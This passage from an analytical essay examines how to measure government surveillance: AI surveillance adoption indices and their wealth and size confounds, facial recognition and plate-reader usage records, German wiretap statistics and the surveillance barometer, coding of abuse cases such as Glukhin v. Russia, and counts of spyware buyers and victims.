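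This is suggestive evidence about motive, which a count of adopters cannot provide. Its weak point is the measure of unrest. GDELT's events include public disapproval, demands and investigations as well as riots and assaults. The average strong democracy had more of these events than the average country in the other group (6,669 against 5,289), presumably because its press reports more. Comparing a country with itself over time removes constant differences in coverage but not surges, and foreign reporters who arrive to cover protests may also uncover camera contracts that would otherwise have stayed unknown.

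The economists also argue that governments facing unrest want Chinese technology in particular. Their evidence is that they found no significant increase in imports from the United States, but their estimates for those imports are too imprecise to rule out an increase as large as the one in imports from China.

### Income per head

The equation controls for total GDP, which mixes two different things. A country's GDP is its population multiplied by its GDP per head, so in logarithms

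log GDP = log population + log GDP per head.

Putting only log GDP into a regression forces population and income per head to have the same effect. Bangladesh and Norway had economies of similar size in the early 2020s, so the regression treats them as equally wealthy, even though Norway's income per head was around thirty times higher. That may be right for a government's total budget, but it is badly wrong for the price of labour. Labour costs matter here because software that replaces human watchers saves more money where wages are high.

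This may help explain why other researchers disagree about China. Unver and Ertan (2022), in *Politics of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, combined trade data from Stanford University, the Carnegie Endowment and the World Bank to test what predicts whether a country buys AI from the United States or China. They used a multinomial logit, a model for choices among several unordered options. Military spending and GDP per head were among the strongest predictors of American exports, and regime type also mattered. Chinese exports followed no robust pattern and did not depend on regime type. The United States therefore sold to a smaller market of wealthy countries, while China sold to governments of every type and income level.

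Their follow-up article, *Democratization, state capacity and developmental correlates of international artificial intelligence trade* (2023), covers 2010 to 2020 and gives more weight to inequality between countries. Chinese AI exports clustered in countries with lower GDP per head, while American exports clustered in relatively wealthy ones.

The two teams' findings on American exports can be reconciled. Beraja and colleagues' raw averages show three times as many American deals in strong democracies, but the difference disappears when they hold total GDP constant. The teams' findings on Chinese exports contradict each other, possibly because Unver and Ertan cover AI and high technology more broadly than surveillance, or because they use different data and regime categories. Unver and Ertan also report that more countries import surveillance and policing products from the United States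 than from China, but Feldstein, whose index was one of their sources, found Chinese suppliers in nearly twice as many countries as American ones. The results evidently depend heavily on what each team counts as a surveillance import.

But income per head would be the easiest explanation to test. If China sells mainly to countries with low incomes, and such countries are more often autocracies or weak democracies, some of the effect of poverty will appear as an effect of regime type in a regression that omits income per head. Beraja and colleagues compared regime type with 167 other characteristics of importing countries and found that it was associated with one of the largest increases in imports from China. But they tried these characteristics one at a time in place of regime type, never alongside it. The decisive test would include population and income per head separately, let each have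 its own effect on surveillance AI, and measure how much of the 22-point gap remains. China's deals do go disproportionately to autocracies and weak democracies, but until someone runs this test, the claim that this is because of their politics is a hypothesis.

### Military spending

Feldstein's preferred predictor of adoption was military spending. He found that 40 of the 50 countries with the largest military budgets in 2018 had AI surveillance. The 2019 index has 75 adopters among 176 countries, which leaves 35 among the other 126. The adoption rate was therefore 80 percent for the 50 biggest spenders and 28 percent for the rest. This gap of 52 percentage points is nearly four times the gap between liberal democracies and closed autocracies.

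The ranking uses total military budgets, though, which equal GDP multiplied by the share of GDP spent on the military. A country with a $2 trillion economy that spends 1 percent on its armed forces has a budget of $20 billion. A country with a $40 billion economy that spends 8 percent has a budget of $3.2 billion. The second country is more militarised in the ordinary sense, yet it ranks far below the first. A list of the top 50 budgets is therefore partly a list of large economies, and the 80 percent figure may reflect economic size more than concern with security.

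A country counts as an adopter if it has one documented system anywhere, so larger countries are more likely to count even if they are no more inclined to use surveillance than smaller ones. Suppose that each city has a 5 percent chance of having a documented system, independently of the others. A country with two cities then has about a 10 percent chance of being counted as an adopter, and a country with fifty has about a 92 percent chance. This distortion is separate from the effect of wealth and also applies to poor, populous countries. Counting systems per million residents or comparing cities of similar size would avoid it.

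Feldstein's explanation allows for both readings. He wrote that countries with large military investments tend to have greater economic and technological capacity as well as specific threats. He also noted that the 40 include poorer states such as Pakistan and Oman along with leading economies such as Germany and Japan. Countries that spend heavily for their size are the informative cases, since wealth alone would not have put them on the list. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could replace total military spending with military spending as a share of GDP, and control for population and income per head. If the share still predicted adoption, that would support the security explanation.

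Spending on police and domestic intelligence might predict AI surveillance even better than military spending does, because armies seldom monitor city cameras. Feldstein suggested comparing internal security spending with levels of AI surveillance. Many of the governments most relevant to this comparison do not publish those figures, so it would have the same reporting bias as the index.

### Systems made at home

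Beraja and colleagues' database records imports, so unlike the AIGS index, it omits systems that a country makes for itself. China appears in it as a buyer, for example of the security equipment that the German company Bosch supplied for the Hong Kong–Zhuhai–Macao Bridge in 2018. The database leaves out the facial recognition that Chinese police forces buy from Chinese firms, although China's investment in that technology has helped the regime repress dissent, according to MIT News's account of earlier research co-written by Beraja.

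The omission of domestic purchases isn't random. Among autocracies and weak democracies, Beraja and colleagues found that countries with less domestic investment in AI bought more of their surveillance AI from China, which suggests that domestic production and imports are substitutes. A country with few import deals may therefore have little surveillance or a large industry of its own. Strong democracies with large technology sectors, such as the United States and Israel, will look like lighter users than they are, and so will China. Because the omission affects both democracies and autocracies, it is hard to tell which way it biases the comparison between them. The remedy is to add domestic contracts from procurement records where these exist and to treat the import figures as a study of trade, as the economists intended.

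### When wealth belongs in the measure

Whether to adjust for wealth depends on the purpose of the measurement. Feldstein's stated aim in 2019 was to identify which countries have "sufficiently advanced tools that allow them to pursue a range of surveillance objectives". This describes capability, and since wealth contributes to capability, subtracting its effect would be a mistake. If a resident of Copenhagen wants to know whether the police could pick a face out of a crowd, it doesn't help to learn that Denmark has about as many cameras as its income would predict.

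On this defence, "liberal democracies are more likely to have AI surveillance" can be true and worth knowing even if wealth explains the whole difference. A government can repurpose the equipment it buys, and later governments inherit it. The figure not adjusted for wealth is therefore the relevant one for someone worried about what would happen if a rich democracy elected an authoritarian leader.

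The adjusted figure is instead meant to estimate a causal effect, which is how much more or less likely a country would be to buy if it had a different regime and the same wealth. But if democratic institutions help countries grow richer, part of democracy's effect on adoption comes through wealth, and controlling for wealth removes that part. An analyst has to decide whether to count it before running the regression, because the data can't determine this. It is sensible to publish both figures and explain which question each one addresses.

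The capability defence is also limited because a yes-or-no entry does not record whether a country has the trained staff and database of faces that make cameras useful. Rich countries are more likely to have both, so the entry may understate how much wealth adds to their capability. An index that relies on this defence should measure staffing, databases and working equipment directly.

Neither figure measures conduct. The 2019 index did not distinguish Denmark from Saudi Arabia, and sorting by income does not either, because both are high-income countries. Controlling for wealth corrects a comparison of which governments buy surveillance technology, but it does not measure how they use it.

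Beraja and colleagues came closer to measuring conduct by looking at elections. Autocracies and weak democracies that imported more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest had larger declines in election quality between 2005–2007 and the end of the study period. They do not claim that the imports caused the decline, and suggest that a government's drive for control may explain both. Imports of American surveillance AI in the same countries were associated with a decline of similar size, though the estimate was less certain. For smart city deals alone, the association with Chinese imports was weak enough to be due to chance. Unver and Ertan (2023) likewise found that countries buying American AI showed the same movement towards autocracy that others had attributed to Chinese AI.

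A rigged election is a poor proxy for surveillance abuse, because a government can rig a vote without using surveillance, and police can track journalists even in a country with clean elections.

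## Measuring how much a system is used

Economists who study the spread of technology distinguish between how long a technology takes to reach a country and how widely people there use it afterwards. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, estimated both for 25 major technologies in 139 countries over the past two centuries. The curve of telephone lines relative to GDP over time, for example, has much the same shape in every country. It sits further to the right in countries where telephones arrived later, and higher in countries where people used them more intensively.

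Differences in how soon countries adopt a technology have narrowed, while differences in how much they use it have widened. Technologies took 42 years on average to reach a country, but the delay has shrunk most in the countries that used to be slow. Comin (2016) notes that mobile phones and the internet reached rich and poor countries within a few years of each other. Intensity of use in non-Western countries averages 47 percent of the Western level, and the gap is wider for recent inventions than for those of 200 years ago. Comin and Mestieri allow for the effect of income on demand, so the gap isn't just due to poor countries buying less of everything.

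Surveillance may not follow the same pattern, because governments run cameras for different reasons than households buy telephones. But if it does, differences in how much governments use the technology will persist or grow even after every country has it.

Researchers can measure how heavily a government uses a surveillance system with sources that range from contract prices to logs of individual searches. The sources that record surveillance most directly are the most informative, but few governments publish them.

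### Money and cameras

In March 2026 the Institute of Development Studies, a British research centre, and the African Digital Rights Network published a study of AI surveillance in 11 African countries: Algeria, Egypt, Kenya, Mauritius, Mozambique, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe (Biometric Update, *Smart City projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks*). It found that their governments had spent at least $2 billion on "smart city" products from Chinese companies (Inter Press Service, *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa*, 2026). The countries have roughly 600 million residents, so $2 billion is a little over $3 per person, spread over all the years the contracts cover. Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026) singles out Nigeria's share of the spending, but Nigeria also has more than a third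 of their combined population.

Where the police publish nothing, spending is often the only figure available, because suppliers and lenders announce contracts. But it is a weak measure of use. A high price may reflect expensive cabling, a costly loan or corruption. Governments also pay before anyone switches the cameras on. A total for Chinese equipment omits other suppliers and the wages of the people watching the screens. Annual running costs would track use more closely than purchase prices.

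Spending reveals little about how much a system is used, because an agency can buy equipment and never use it. The British Transport Police spent £320,000 on a facial recognition trial that scanned more than 500,000 faces, according to Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. That is about 64 pence a face, which can't be calculated from the spending alone.

The number of cameras per person is a slightly better measure because it counts physical equipment. Comparitech, a consumer technology website, publishes a well-known ranking of cities by this measure. For Chinese cities, it has divided an estimate of the country's total number of cameras by the national population, so the ranking doesn't show which Chinese cities are more heavily watched than others. Counts also differ in whether they include cameras in shops and homes.

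Even an exact count of cameras would not show how the police use the footage. In October 2026 French police were using footage from 80,000 cameras to identify rioters, according to Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026), a daily digest of surveillance news. That is about 120 cameras per 100,000 residents, and the figure was presumably similar a month earlier, when nobody was searching the footage for rioters. Poscher, Kilchling and Landerer (2022) left ordinary public video out of their calculations in *Überwachungsbarometer für Deutschland*, a proposal for measuring surveillance in Germany. They reasoned that operators delete the footage within 48 hours and that recording alone intrudes only slightly on people's rights. That reasoning no longer holds once software checks every passing face.

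### Faces scanned in London

In live facial recognition, cameras on a van or lamppost film a street, software compares each face with a watchlist, and an alert goes to nearby officers, who decide whether to stop the person. British police forces publish unusually detailed records of its use. In 2025 London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than 3.5 million faces and made 1,010 arrests, according to South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition*. The force counted 12 false alerts that year, according to its own *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*.

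| Deployment | Faces scanned | Arrests | Arrests per 10,000 faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, 2025 | 3.5 million | 1,010 | 2.9 |
| Metropolitan Police, Croydon pilot, October 2025 to March 2026 | 470,000 | 173 | 3.7 |
| Greater Manchester Police, five deployments, December 2025 and January 2026 | 85,831 | 14 | 1.6 |
| British Transport Police trial | over 500,000 | 0 | 0 |

The number of faces scanned is the best measure of intensity here, but it counts the same person again each time they pass the cameras. Someone who walks past every working day for a month adds about twenty faces, and tourists are counted too. The *South West Londoner*'s phrase "3.5 million Londoners' faces" therefore overstates how many residents the police scanned. Arrests measure the results of scanning, which can vary widely at the same intensity. The British Transport Police scanned about as many faces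 as the Croydon pilot did, but made no arrests as a direct result of facial recognition.

A system's results also look different depending on the denominator. The Croydon pilot led to one arrest every 35 minutes of deployment, according to UKPOL's *Met Police Says Facial Recognition Pilot Helped Arrest Wanted Offenders*. It also scanned about 2,700 faces for every arrest. At 35 minutes each, the pilot's 173 arrests imply that the cameras ran for about 100 hours over six months, or little more than four full days.

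False alerts need the same care. Twelve false alerts in 3.5 million faces is about one for every 290,000 faces, but also one for every 84 arrests, which is more relevant to someone an officer has just stopped. In the year to September 2025, eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The force called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether the imbalance is significant depends on the racial make-up of the crowd. If 40 percent of the crowd had been Black, eight or more out of ten would happen by chance about once in 80 times. The crowd would have to be about half Black for the result not to be significant by the usual standard. A face count doesn't record the crowd's make-up or how many wanted people the software missed.

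Greater Manchester Police go further and publish an entry for each deployment in their *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026), with the hours, watchlist size, alerts, outcomes and number of faces scanned. On 29 December 2025, cameras in the city centre scanned 34,400 faces in under four and a half hours. On 9 January they scanned 10,103 in five and a half. Counting deployments would treat the two days as equal, and counting hours would rank 9 January higher, even though the cameras scanned far fewer faces that day. A measure of use should also include the size of the watchlist, which was about 9,000 entries on both days, because checking a crowd against ten suspected murderers is a much narrower search than checking it against 9,000 people.

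Unlike an adoption count, these records also show when use grows in a country already counted as an adopter, such as the United Kingdom. The Metropolitan Police planned to put fixed cameras in London's West End and Soho by the end of 2026, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026), and permanent ones were due on Oxford Street in December.

### Searches of number plates

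Search logs can show what officers were looking for when they used a system, which a count of scanned faces does not. The best-known logs come from Flock Safety, an American company whose roadside cameras photograph passing cars and read their number plates. Police can search the stored records, often including those of other agencies across the country. The audit log records the agency, the time and the reason the officer typed in for each search.

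The Atlas of Surveillance, a database run by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and the University of Nevada, Reno, counts adopters by recording which American police agencies have plate readers. In 2025 the EFF analysed logs of more than 12 million searches on Flock's plate reader system, made by over 3,900 agencies in about ten months. The average is roughly 3,000 searches per agency, which cannot be calculated from a list of adopters.

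The reasons officers logged were more informative than the total number of searches. The group found that more than 50 agencies had run searches connected with protests. The news site 404 Media reported that in May 2025 a Texas sheriff's officer searched more than 83,000 cameras for a woman and gave the reason that she had had an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety. In Sedgwick, Kansas, a police chief used Flock cameras 228 times to follow his former girlfriend and her new partner. Those 228 searches would be too few to notice in a national total of 12 million, so researchers measuring intensity can find such cases only if they can read the individual entries.

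Logs can also show use by agencies that own no cameras. 404 Media found that local officers had run Flock searches for federal immigration authorities, which had no contract with the company at the time. Crow's Nest reported that in October 2026 the executive of Ulster County, New York, barred county agencies from deploying Flock cameras. A count of adopters could then exclude the county, but only a log would show whether its officers still searched their neighbours' cameras.

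A search count has its own weaknesses. One search may cover a single car park or 83,000 cameras, so a report should also give the number of cameras searched. Officers often enter a reason as vague as "investigation", and those who know that outsiders will read the log have an incentive to be vague. The count also leaves out the millions of drivers whose plates the cameras recorded but nobody looked up. A full measure would report the number of plates read separately from the number of searches.

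### Wiretaps and records requests

Interception statistics are older than AI surveillance and come closer to official accounts. Germany's Federal Office of Justice publishes the number of orders prosecutors obtain each year to listen to calls or read messages. According to figures compiled by Poscher and colleagues, prosecutors obtained 16,463 orders in 2008, 23,382 in 2014 and 18,225 in 2019. The 2019 total was about 22 per 100,000 residents.

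Measured by wiretaps, surveillance in Germany hardly grew. But orders for traffic data, which show who contacted whom and when, almost doubled from 13,904 in 2008 to 27,405 in 2019. Official queries about who holds which bank account rose from 72,611 in 2005 to 939,488 in 2018. Wiretaps may stay level while authorities turn to other records, so one series should not be used to measure all surveillance.

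Comparing countries is harder because authorities count orders differently. Some count each tapped line and others each person, so a suspect with three phones may appear once or three times. Poscher and colleagues found no binding uniform rule even within Germany. Extensions of existing orders made up 2,717 of the 18,225 orders in 2019. In their own published counts, Apple, Google and Microsoft together reported 58,413 requests from German authorities that year. Adding these to the official figures would count some investigations twice, since one investigation can lead to requests to several companies.

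### The German surveillance barometer

A wiretap, a bank query and a passenger record intrude on people's lives to different degrees, so the surveillance barometer of the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law in Freiburg weights each type of access rather than counting them all equally. The institute calls this weight "intensity", but it measures how intrusive a power is, not how much the authorities use it.

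In the 2022 version, Poscher and colleagues rated each power from 1 to 10 on 16 criteria, including secrecy, duration, the need for a judge's approval and the number of uninvolved people affected. A power's intrusiveness is the weighted average of these ratings. They then tried two formulas:

Model A: score = number of accesses × intrusiveness ÷ 1,000

Model B: score = frequency band (1 to 10) × intrusiveness

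| Measure in 2019 | Accesses | Intrusiveness | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline passenger records sent to federal police | 249,799,750 | 8.33 | 2,080,832 | 83.3 |
| Bank account queries by law enforcement | 186,575 | 8.11 | 1,513 | 81.1 |
| Wiretap orders in criminal cases | 18,225 | 5.31 | 97 | 47.8 |

With the same data and weights, the burden from passenger records is over 20,000 times greater than that from wiretaps in Model A, and less than twice as great in Model B. Poscher and colleagues proposed running both models in parallel because the constitutional court had never settled how to weigh mass collection against surveillance of individuals.

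Neither formula is satisfactory. In Model B the top band starts at 30,000, so 186,575 bank queries and 250 million passenger records receive the same frequency value. Model A counts breadth twice, once in the number of accesses and again in the intrusiveness rating, where the number of uninvolved people affected is one of the four heaviest criteria. That criterion partly explains why a passenger record rates as more intrusive than a tapped phone, which many readers will find odd. Without it, the ratings would be about 8.0 and 6.2, a gap of under two points instead of three.

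Kilchling and Ellebrecht (2026), in *How to Design a Surveillance Barometer Model*, describe the current version, which separates a power's severity (S) from the legal safeguards that mitigate it (M):

intrusiveness = S − S × 0.15 × M/10

score = intrusiveness × frequency

Frequency will run from 1 to 10 on a logarithmic scale, calculated from the number of measures per 100,000 residents. This keeps rare measures visible beside mass queries, since going from 10 uses to 20 raises the value as much as going from 100,000 to 200,000.

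The published results so far cover only intrusiveness. Ratings for the laws in force in 2022 ranged from 3.1 to 7.3, with a mean of 5.3. The state of Saxony's powers had the lowest average, and Saarland's had the highest. These figures describe what the law allows, and a state with intrusive powers may hardly use them. The Max Planck Society's *A Tool for Democratic Transparency* (2026) reports that the online platform launched in May 2026 lists 5,256 powers. Intrusiveness ratings will follow in a second phase and frequencies in a third, once the authorities keep better statistics.

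The factor of 0.15 limits the reduction from safeguards to 15 percent of a score. Kilchling and Ellebrecht chose this cap so that a secret search of someone's computer, which has strict safeguards, would not score the same as a routine request for subscriber details. As a result, the law has little effect on the score. For a power with a severity of 6, moving from the weakest safeguards found in Germany to the strongest lowers intrusiveness from 5.9 to 5.3. External control makes up one-fortieth of the safeguards' weight, so even for the most severe powers, going from the worst rating to the best changes the score by only about 0.03 points. The barometer therefore cannot replace a separate measure of oversight.

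The weights also reflect disagreements among judges, because the institute derived its criteria from the case law of Germany's constitutional court. In the court's 2010 ruling on retaining telephone metadata, the majority called the interference particularly serious, while one dissenting judge considered it minor. Gerson (2022), in *Wunsch und Wirklichkeit einer Überwachungsgesamtrechnung*, asks whether legal methods can "measure" intrusiveness at all. Pohle (2019), in *Freiheitsbestandsanalyse statt ÜGR*, had already objected that a total surveillance account could not do all that was promised of it.

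Technical errors can distort a rating too. heise online's *Monitoring* criticises the institute's 2025 study for assuming that an internet address leads to a single connection. Providers often put many customers behind one address, so a query can affect far more people than that assumption implies. This mistake is easy to correct, but the disagreement over how much a wiretap should weigh against a passenger record is harder to settle, so anyone who reuses the barometer should publish the unweighted counts beside the scores.

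### Two adopters compared

Unweighted counts are enough when two agencies use the same technology in the same way. Police in London and Sussex, a coastal area to its south, both use live facial recognition, so both would count as adopters. Sussex Police scanned 180,000 faces in about three months, with 61 alerts, none of them false, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*.

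| | London | Sussex |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | 3.5 million | 180,000 |
| Period | 12 months | 3 months |
| Residents (approximate) | 9.1 million | 1.7 million |
| Faces per 100,000 residents in the period | 38,500 | 10,600 |
| Faces per 100,000 residents per year | 38,500 | 42,400 |

London's raw total of faces scanned is nineteen times that of Sussex. Dividing by population reduces the ratio to less than four. Converting both figures to annual rates as well puts Sussex slightly ahead.

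The annual figure for Sussex is unreliable because it is four times a three-month count from eight van deployments. If the vans went out less often for the rest of the year, Sussex's rate would fall well below London's. London's rate will also rise with its fixed cameras. Dividing by the number of residents is imperfect too for places with many visitors, such as Oxford Street or Brighton. Even so, the totals alone would have badly misled a reader about which residents were more likely to have their faces scanned.

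### Agencies that publish nothing

This comparison was possible only because both forces disclosed their figures, and every strong measure of use depends on such disclosure. Police forces tend to publish logs when a law, a court or public pressure makes them, so the most detailed data come from agencies that already face some accountability. For the 11 African governments, the March 2026 study gives a spending total but nothing comparable to Manchester's register.

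Rich democracies have gaps in their data too. When the Max Planck researchers asked German authorities how often they used their powers, the intelligence services refused to answer, citing secrecy, heise online reported. Most police forces could not answer because their case systems do not routinely record which legal power an officer relied on. Kilchling and Ellebrecht add that some agencies still compile annual counts by going through paper files, and that others switched off automatic record-keeping so that managers could not use it to monitor staff.

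An index maker who enters zero for agencies that publish no figures rewards them for withholding the data. Suppose a country has three police forces, each serving the same number of residents. One reports 40,000 faces scanned per 100,000 residents, another reports 10,000, and the third publishes nothing. Entering zero for the third force gives a national average of about 16,700 and makes that force look the most restrained. Leaving it out gives 25,000, but treating that as the national average assumes that the third force scans at the average rate of the other two. The index should give 25,000 as the rate for the two-thirds of residents covered by the data, about 16,700 as the minimum for the whole country, and "unknown" for the third force.

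A dataset should record a zero only when someone has measured it. On 15 January 2026, Greater Manchester Police ran their cameras at the city's airport for six hours, with more than 9,000 entries on the watchlist, and logged no alerts. That is a measured zero. If another force with the same cameras publishes no log, it might have had no alerts that day or five hundred, so the dataset should leave its figure blank.

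## Measuring abuse

Records of use show how often an agency searches or scans, but not whether a given search was an abuse. Human rights law sets four tests for abuse. Surveillance must be based on a clear, publicly available law, pursue a legitimate aim, be necessary for that aim, and be proportionate to it. Judges apply these tests in long judgments, but researchers who want to compare hundreds of cases need short questions that two people can answer separately and mostly agree on.

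| Test | Question about the case |
|---|---|
| Legality | Did a published law, in force at the time, authorise this use and limit whom the agency could target and why? |
| Legitimate aim | Did the agency pursue an aim that human rights law accepts, such as preventing crime, and do its actions fit that aim? |
| Necessity | Was there a pressing need that less intrusive means could not have met? |
| Proportionality | Did the expected benefit justify the harm to the target and to everyone else whose data the agency processed? |

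Coders answer yes, no or unknown for each of the four tests. A single "no" makes the case an abuse, because surveillance has to pass every test, and four "yes" answers clear it. Any other case stays unresolved. If coders judge 100 cases and find 30 abuses, 20 passes and 50 unresolved, the share of abuses is between 30 and 80 percent, and an index should publish that range.

Legality is usually the easiest question to answer consistently, since both coders can read the same statute. Necessity and proportionality take more judgement, so an index should report how often its coders agreed on each question as well as overall.

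### A demonstrator on the Moscow metro

Cases to code are easy to find. Privacy International's *Global Report on the Authoritarian use of Technology* (2026) collects examples involving facial recognition, spyware, phone extraction, social media monitoring and mass interception. Its chapter on facial recognition includes a section on protests and gives examples from Brazil, the United Kingdom, and Israel and the Occupied Palestinian Territories. The campaign group chose its cases to illustrate a trend, so nobody can calculate a rate of abuse from them.

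The report's central term, "authoritarian use of technology", is also broader than abuse. Privacy International defines it as use that systematically undermines democratic principles, erodes the rule of law, exerts significant social and political control, or makes surveillance of people and their communities seem normal. A coder can judge whether the police were entitled to identify one protester, but can't tell from a single case file whether surveillance has become normal across a whole country.

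*Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) is a good case to code because the European Court of Human Rights examined it. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin, a protester, rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing prison over peaceful protests. Police found pictures of the demonstration on Telegram and arrested Glukhin in the metro a week later. A Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles, then about €280, for not notifying the authorities of the demonstration in advance.

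Before applying the four tests, a coder has to establish that the surveillance happened. Russian law did not require the police to record their use of facial recognition, so Glukhin had no document to prove they had used it. The judges accepted that they had, partly because nothing else explained how the police had identified him so quickly.

| Test | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Legality | Unknown | The judges strongly doubted that the law was precise enough but did not decide the point |
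| Legitimate aim | Yes | The judges were willing to assume that the aim was to prevent crime |
| Necessity | No | The demonstration was peaceful and endangered nobody, so there was no pressing need |
| Proportionality | No | The police used a very intrusive method over a minor offence |

The Court combines the last two tests into one, asking whether a measure was "necessary in a democratic society". The case is an abuse either way, and would have been even if Russia's law had been perfectly clear.

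The table codes the identification of one man. The metro's cameras also filmed every other passenger, and scanning all of them to find him may itself have been disproportionate. An index needs a rule, set in advance, for whether a case means a person, an operation or a whole system. Otherwise one metro network could count as one abuse or as several million.

Court rulings are strong evidence about individual cases, but counting them is misleading. Russia left the Council of Europe in 2022, and the European Court of Human Rights cannot rule on anything the Russian police have done since 16 September of that year. A chart of the Court's findings by date of conduct would therefore show Russian violations falling to zero after that date, regardless of what the police did.

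### Counting buyers of spyware

Spyware is software that an agency secretly installs on a phone to read its messages or switch on its microphone. The AIGS index does not cover spyware, but researchers have counted both the governments that buy it and the people whose phones it attacks. Comparing these counts is a good way to see how far an adoption count can differ from a measure of harm.

Feldstein and Brian Kot's inventory for the Carnegie Endowment (2023) lists 74 governments that obtained spyware or phone-forensics tools from private companies between 2011 and 2023. Freedom House's *How Pall Mall Process Can Help Combat Commercial Spyware Abuse* reports that 49 governments are suspected of having such tools, but that figure comes from a survey of only about 70 countries. In April 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said around 100 countries had bought commercial intrusion software,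 up from 80 in 2023, according to SOFX's *NCSC CEO Warns “Cybersecurity Naivety” Must End* (2026).

The rise from 80 to 100 is easy to overinterpret. SC Media's *State-purchased spyware prevalent* explains that the 2023 figure covered purchases over the previous ten years. If the 2026 figure is cumulative too, a government that bought spyware in 2014 and later gave it up still counts, and the total can never fall. Michael Casey, then head of the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center, put the number of buyers at "nearly 100" well before the British did (Breaking Defense, 2025). He added "and they're using it", but gave no figures for use.

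Of the 74 governments in the inventory, 44 were autocracies and 30 were democracies. Using V-Dem's totals for 2021, that is about 49 percent of autocracies and 34 percent of democracies. In the 2022 edition of the AIGS index, the share was higher among democracies, at 58 percent compared with 50 percent of autocracies. Whether autocracies or democracies look like the heavier users therefore depends on the technology. It may also depend on where investigators look, since researchers who study spyware tend to start with governments they already suspect of abusing it.

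### Counting victims

The best public list of victims by country comes from WhatsApp's lawsuit against NSO Group, the Israeli company behind the spyware Pegasus. In 2019 NSO's software exploited a flaw in WhatsApp to attack the phones of 1,223 people in about two months, VSquare reports. The list became public in April 2025 and covers 51 countries, according to The Wire. Seven of them (Mexico, India, Bahrain, Morocco, Pakistan, Indonesia and Israel) account for 870 of the victims, or 71 percent.

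CTech, an Israeli technology news site, notes that earlier reports had named Mexico, India, Bahrain and Morocco as NSO customers, and that NSO may not sell Pegasus to Syria. The last column of the table uses approximate populations for 2019.

| Country | Reported NSO customer | Victims on WhatsApp's list | Victims per million residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | Yes | 456 | 3.6 |
| India | Yes | 100 | 0.07 |
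| Bahrain | Yes | 82 | 55 |
| Morocco | Yes | 69 | 1.9 |
| Syria | No | 11 | 0.6 |

The first four countries score the same in a count of buyers. Mexico has by far the most victims. Bahrain has the most relative to its population, with a rate more than 700 times India's. Syria, which cannot buy Pegasus, also ranks above India on that measure, although India reportedly bought it.

Syria is on the list because the list records where the victims were, not who attacked them. CTech suggests that foreign governments or intelligence services may have targeted the people there. Such attacks are common enough to distort a ranking. Freedom House has identified 48 governments that pursue exiles and refugees abroad, and at least 19 of them use commercial spyware. A dataset should therefore have one column for the victim's location, to measure the danger to a country's residents, and another for the government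 responsible, to measure that government's conduct. The second column should be left blank when nobody has established which government was responsible.

Even the published numbers need checking. CTech gives 423 victims for Mexico, while VSquare, The Wire and BOOM's *India Ranks Second in Pegasus Spyware Targets, Reveals Meta Court Filing* all give 456. The list has 100 names for India, but WhatsApp told the Indian government in 2019 that there were 121.

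Counting victims has one clear advantage over counting buyers, since it can include governments that write their own spyware. The NCSC's *UK and allies expose spyware used by Iranian state actors* describes malware that Iranian state actors used against dissidents, activists and journalists. Those victims belong in a measure of abuse whether or not Iran bought any spyware.

### Phones that nobody tested

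Forensic checks of phones can miss most spyware victims, and in Poland they had found about one in 200. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto that examines phones for traces of spyware, had publicly confirmed three Polish victims of Pegasus by the end of 2021. In April 2024 Poland's prosecutor general reported that the security services had used it on 578 people between 2017 and 2022, with a peak of 162 in 2021, according to TVN24's *Prosecutor General*.

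Forensic researchers can examine only the phones people bring them, mostly those of journalists, activists and politicians who already suspect surveillance. Amnesty International's Security Lab tested 67 phones for the Pegasus Project, a 2021 investigation by a group of news organisations, and found traces of an infection or an attempted one on 37 (55 percent). The phones belonged to people whose numbers were on a leaked list of possible targets, so this rate can't be generalised to other people. The other 30 tests were inconclusive, and some of the owners had replaced their phones. Android phones also keep fewer of the records the test needs, so victims are harder to find in countries where few people own iPhones.

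A determined search of one community can change a country's total. WhatsApp's list has 22 victims in Spain. In *CatalanGate* (2022), Citizen Lab looked at people connected with the Catalan independence movement and found at least 65 who had been targeted or infected with spyware. The two figures do not conflict, because they cover different periods and Citizen Lab looked for more than one method of attack. But a ranking that used 65 for Spain and WhatsApp's figures for other countries would partly reflect how hard someone had searched in each country.

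The solution is to publish the number of phones tested, how their owners came forward and how many tests were inconclusive. Company notifications reach more people than forensic laboratories can, but they are weaker evidence. By November 2026 Apple had warned iPhone users in 99 countries, including German members of parliament and officials, about spyware, but no infections were confirmed, according to IBTimes UK's *Apple Issues iPhone Spyware Warnings in 99 Countries* (2026). Apple's figure counts the countries where recipients were, so its similarity to the British estimate of around 100 buyers is a coincidence.

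### Governments that report on their predecessors

Poland's count of 578 people is better than any forensic count because it comes from the state's own records. It became public because voters had replaced the government. The new coalition had accused its predecessor, led by the Law and Justice party, of buying Pegasus to spy on people, according to PAP's *Over 500 people were targeted with Pegasus spyware says minister* (2024). The report to parliament gave the number of people under "end device operational surveillance" without naming Pegasus, but a spokeswoman confirmed that the term referred to Pegasus, according to Notes from Poland's *Almost 600 people targeted with Pegasus spyware under former Polish government* (2024).

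If disclosure usually depends on an election, official victim counts will come mostly from countries where voters can remove the government. Poland would then look worse than a neighbour whose rulers used spyware more and stayed in power. John Scott-Railton told American legislators that many spyware customers operate without any clear oversight or accountability (*John Scott-Railton Delivers Testimony to House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence*). Those governments are the least likely to publish victim counts.

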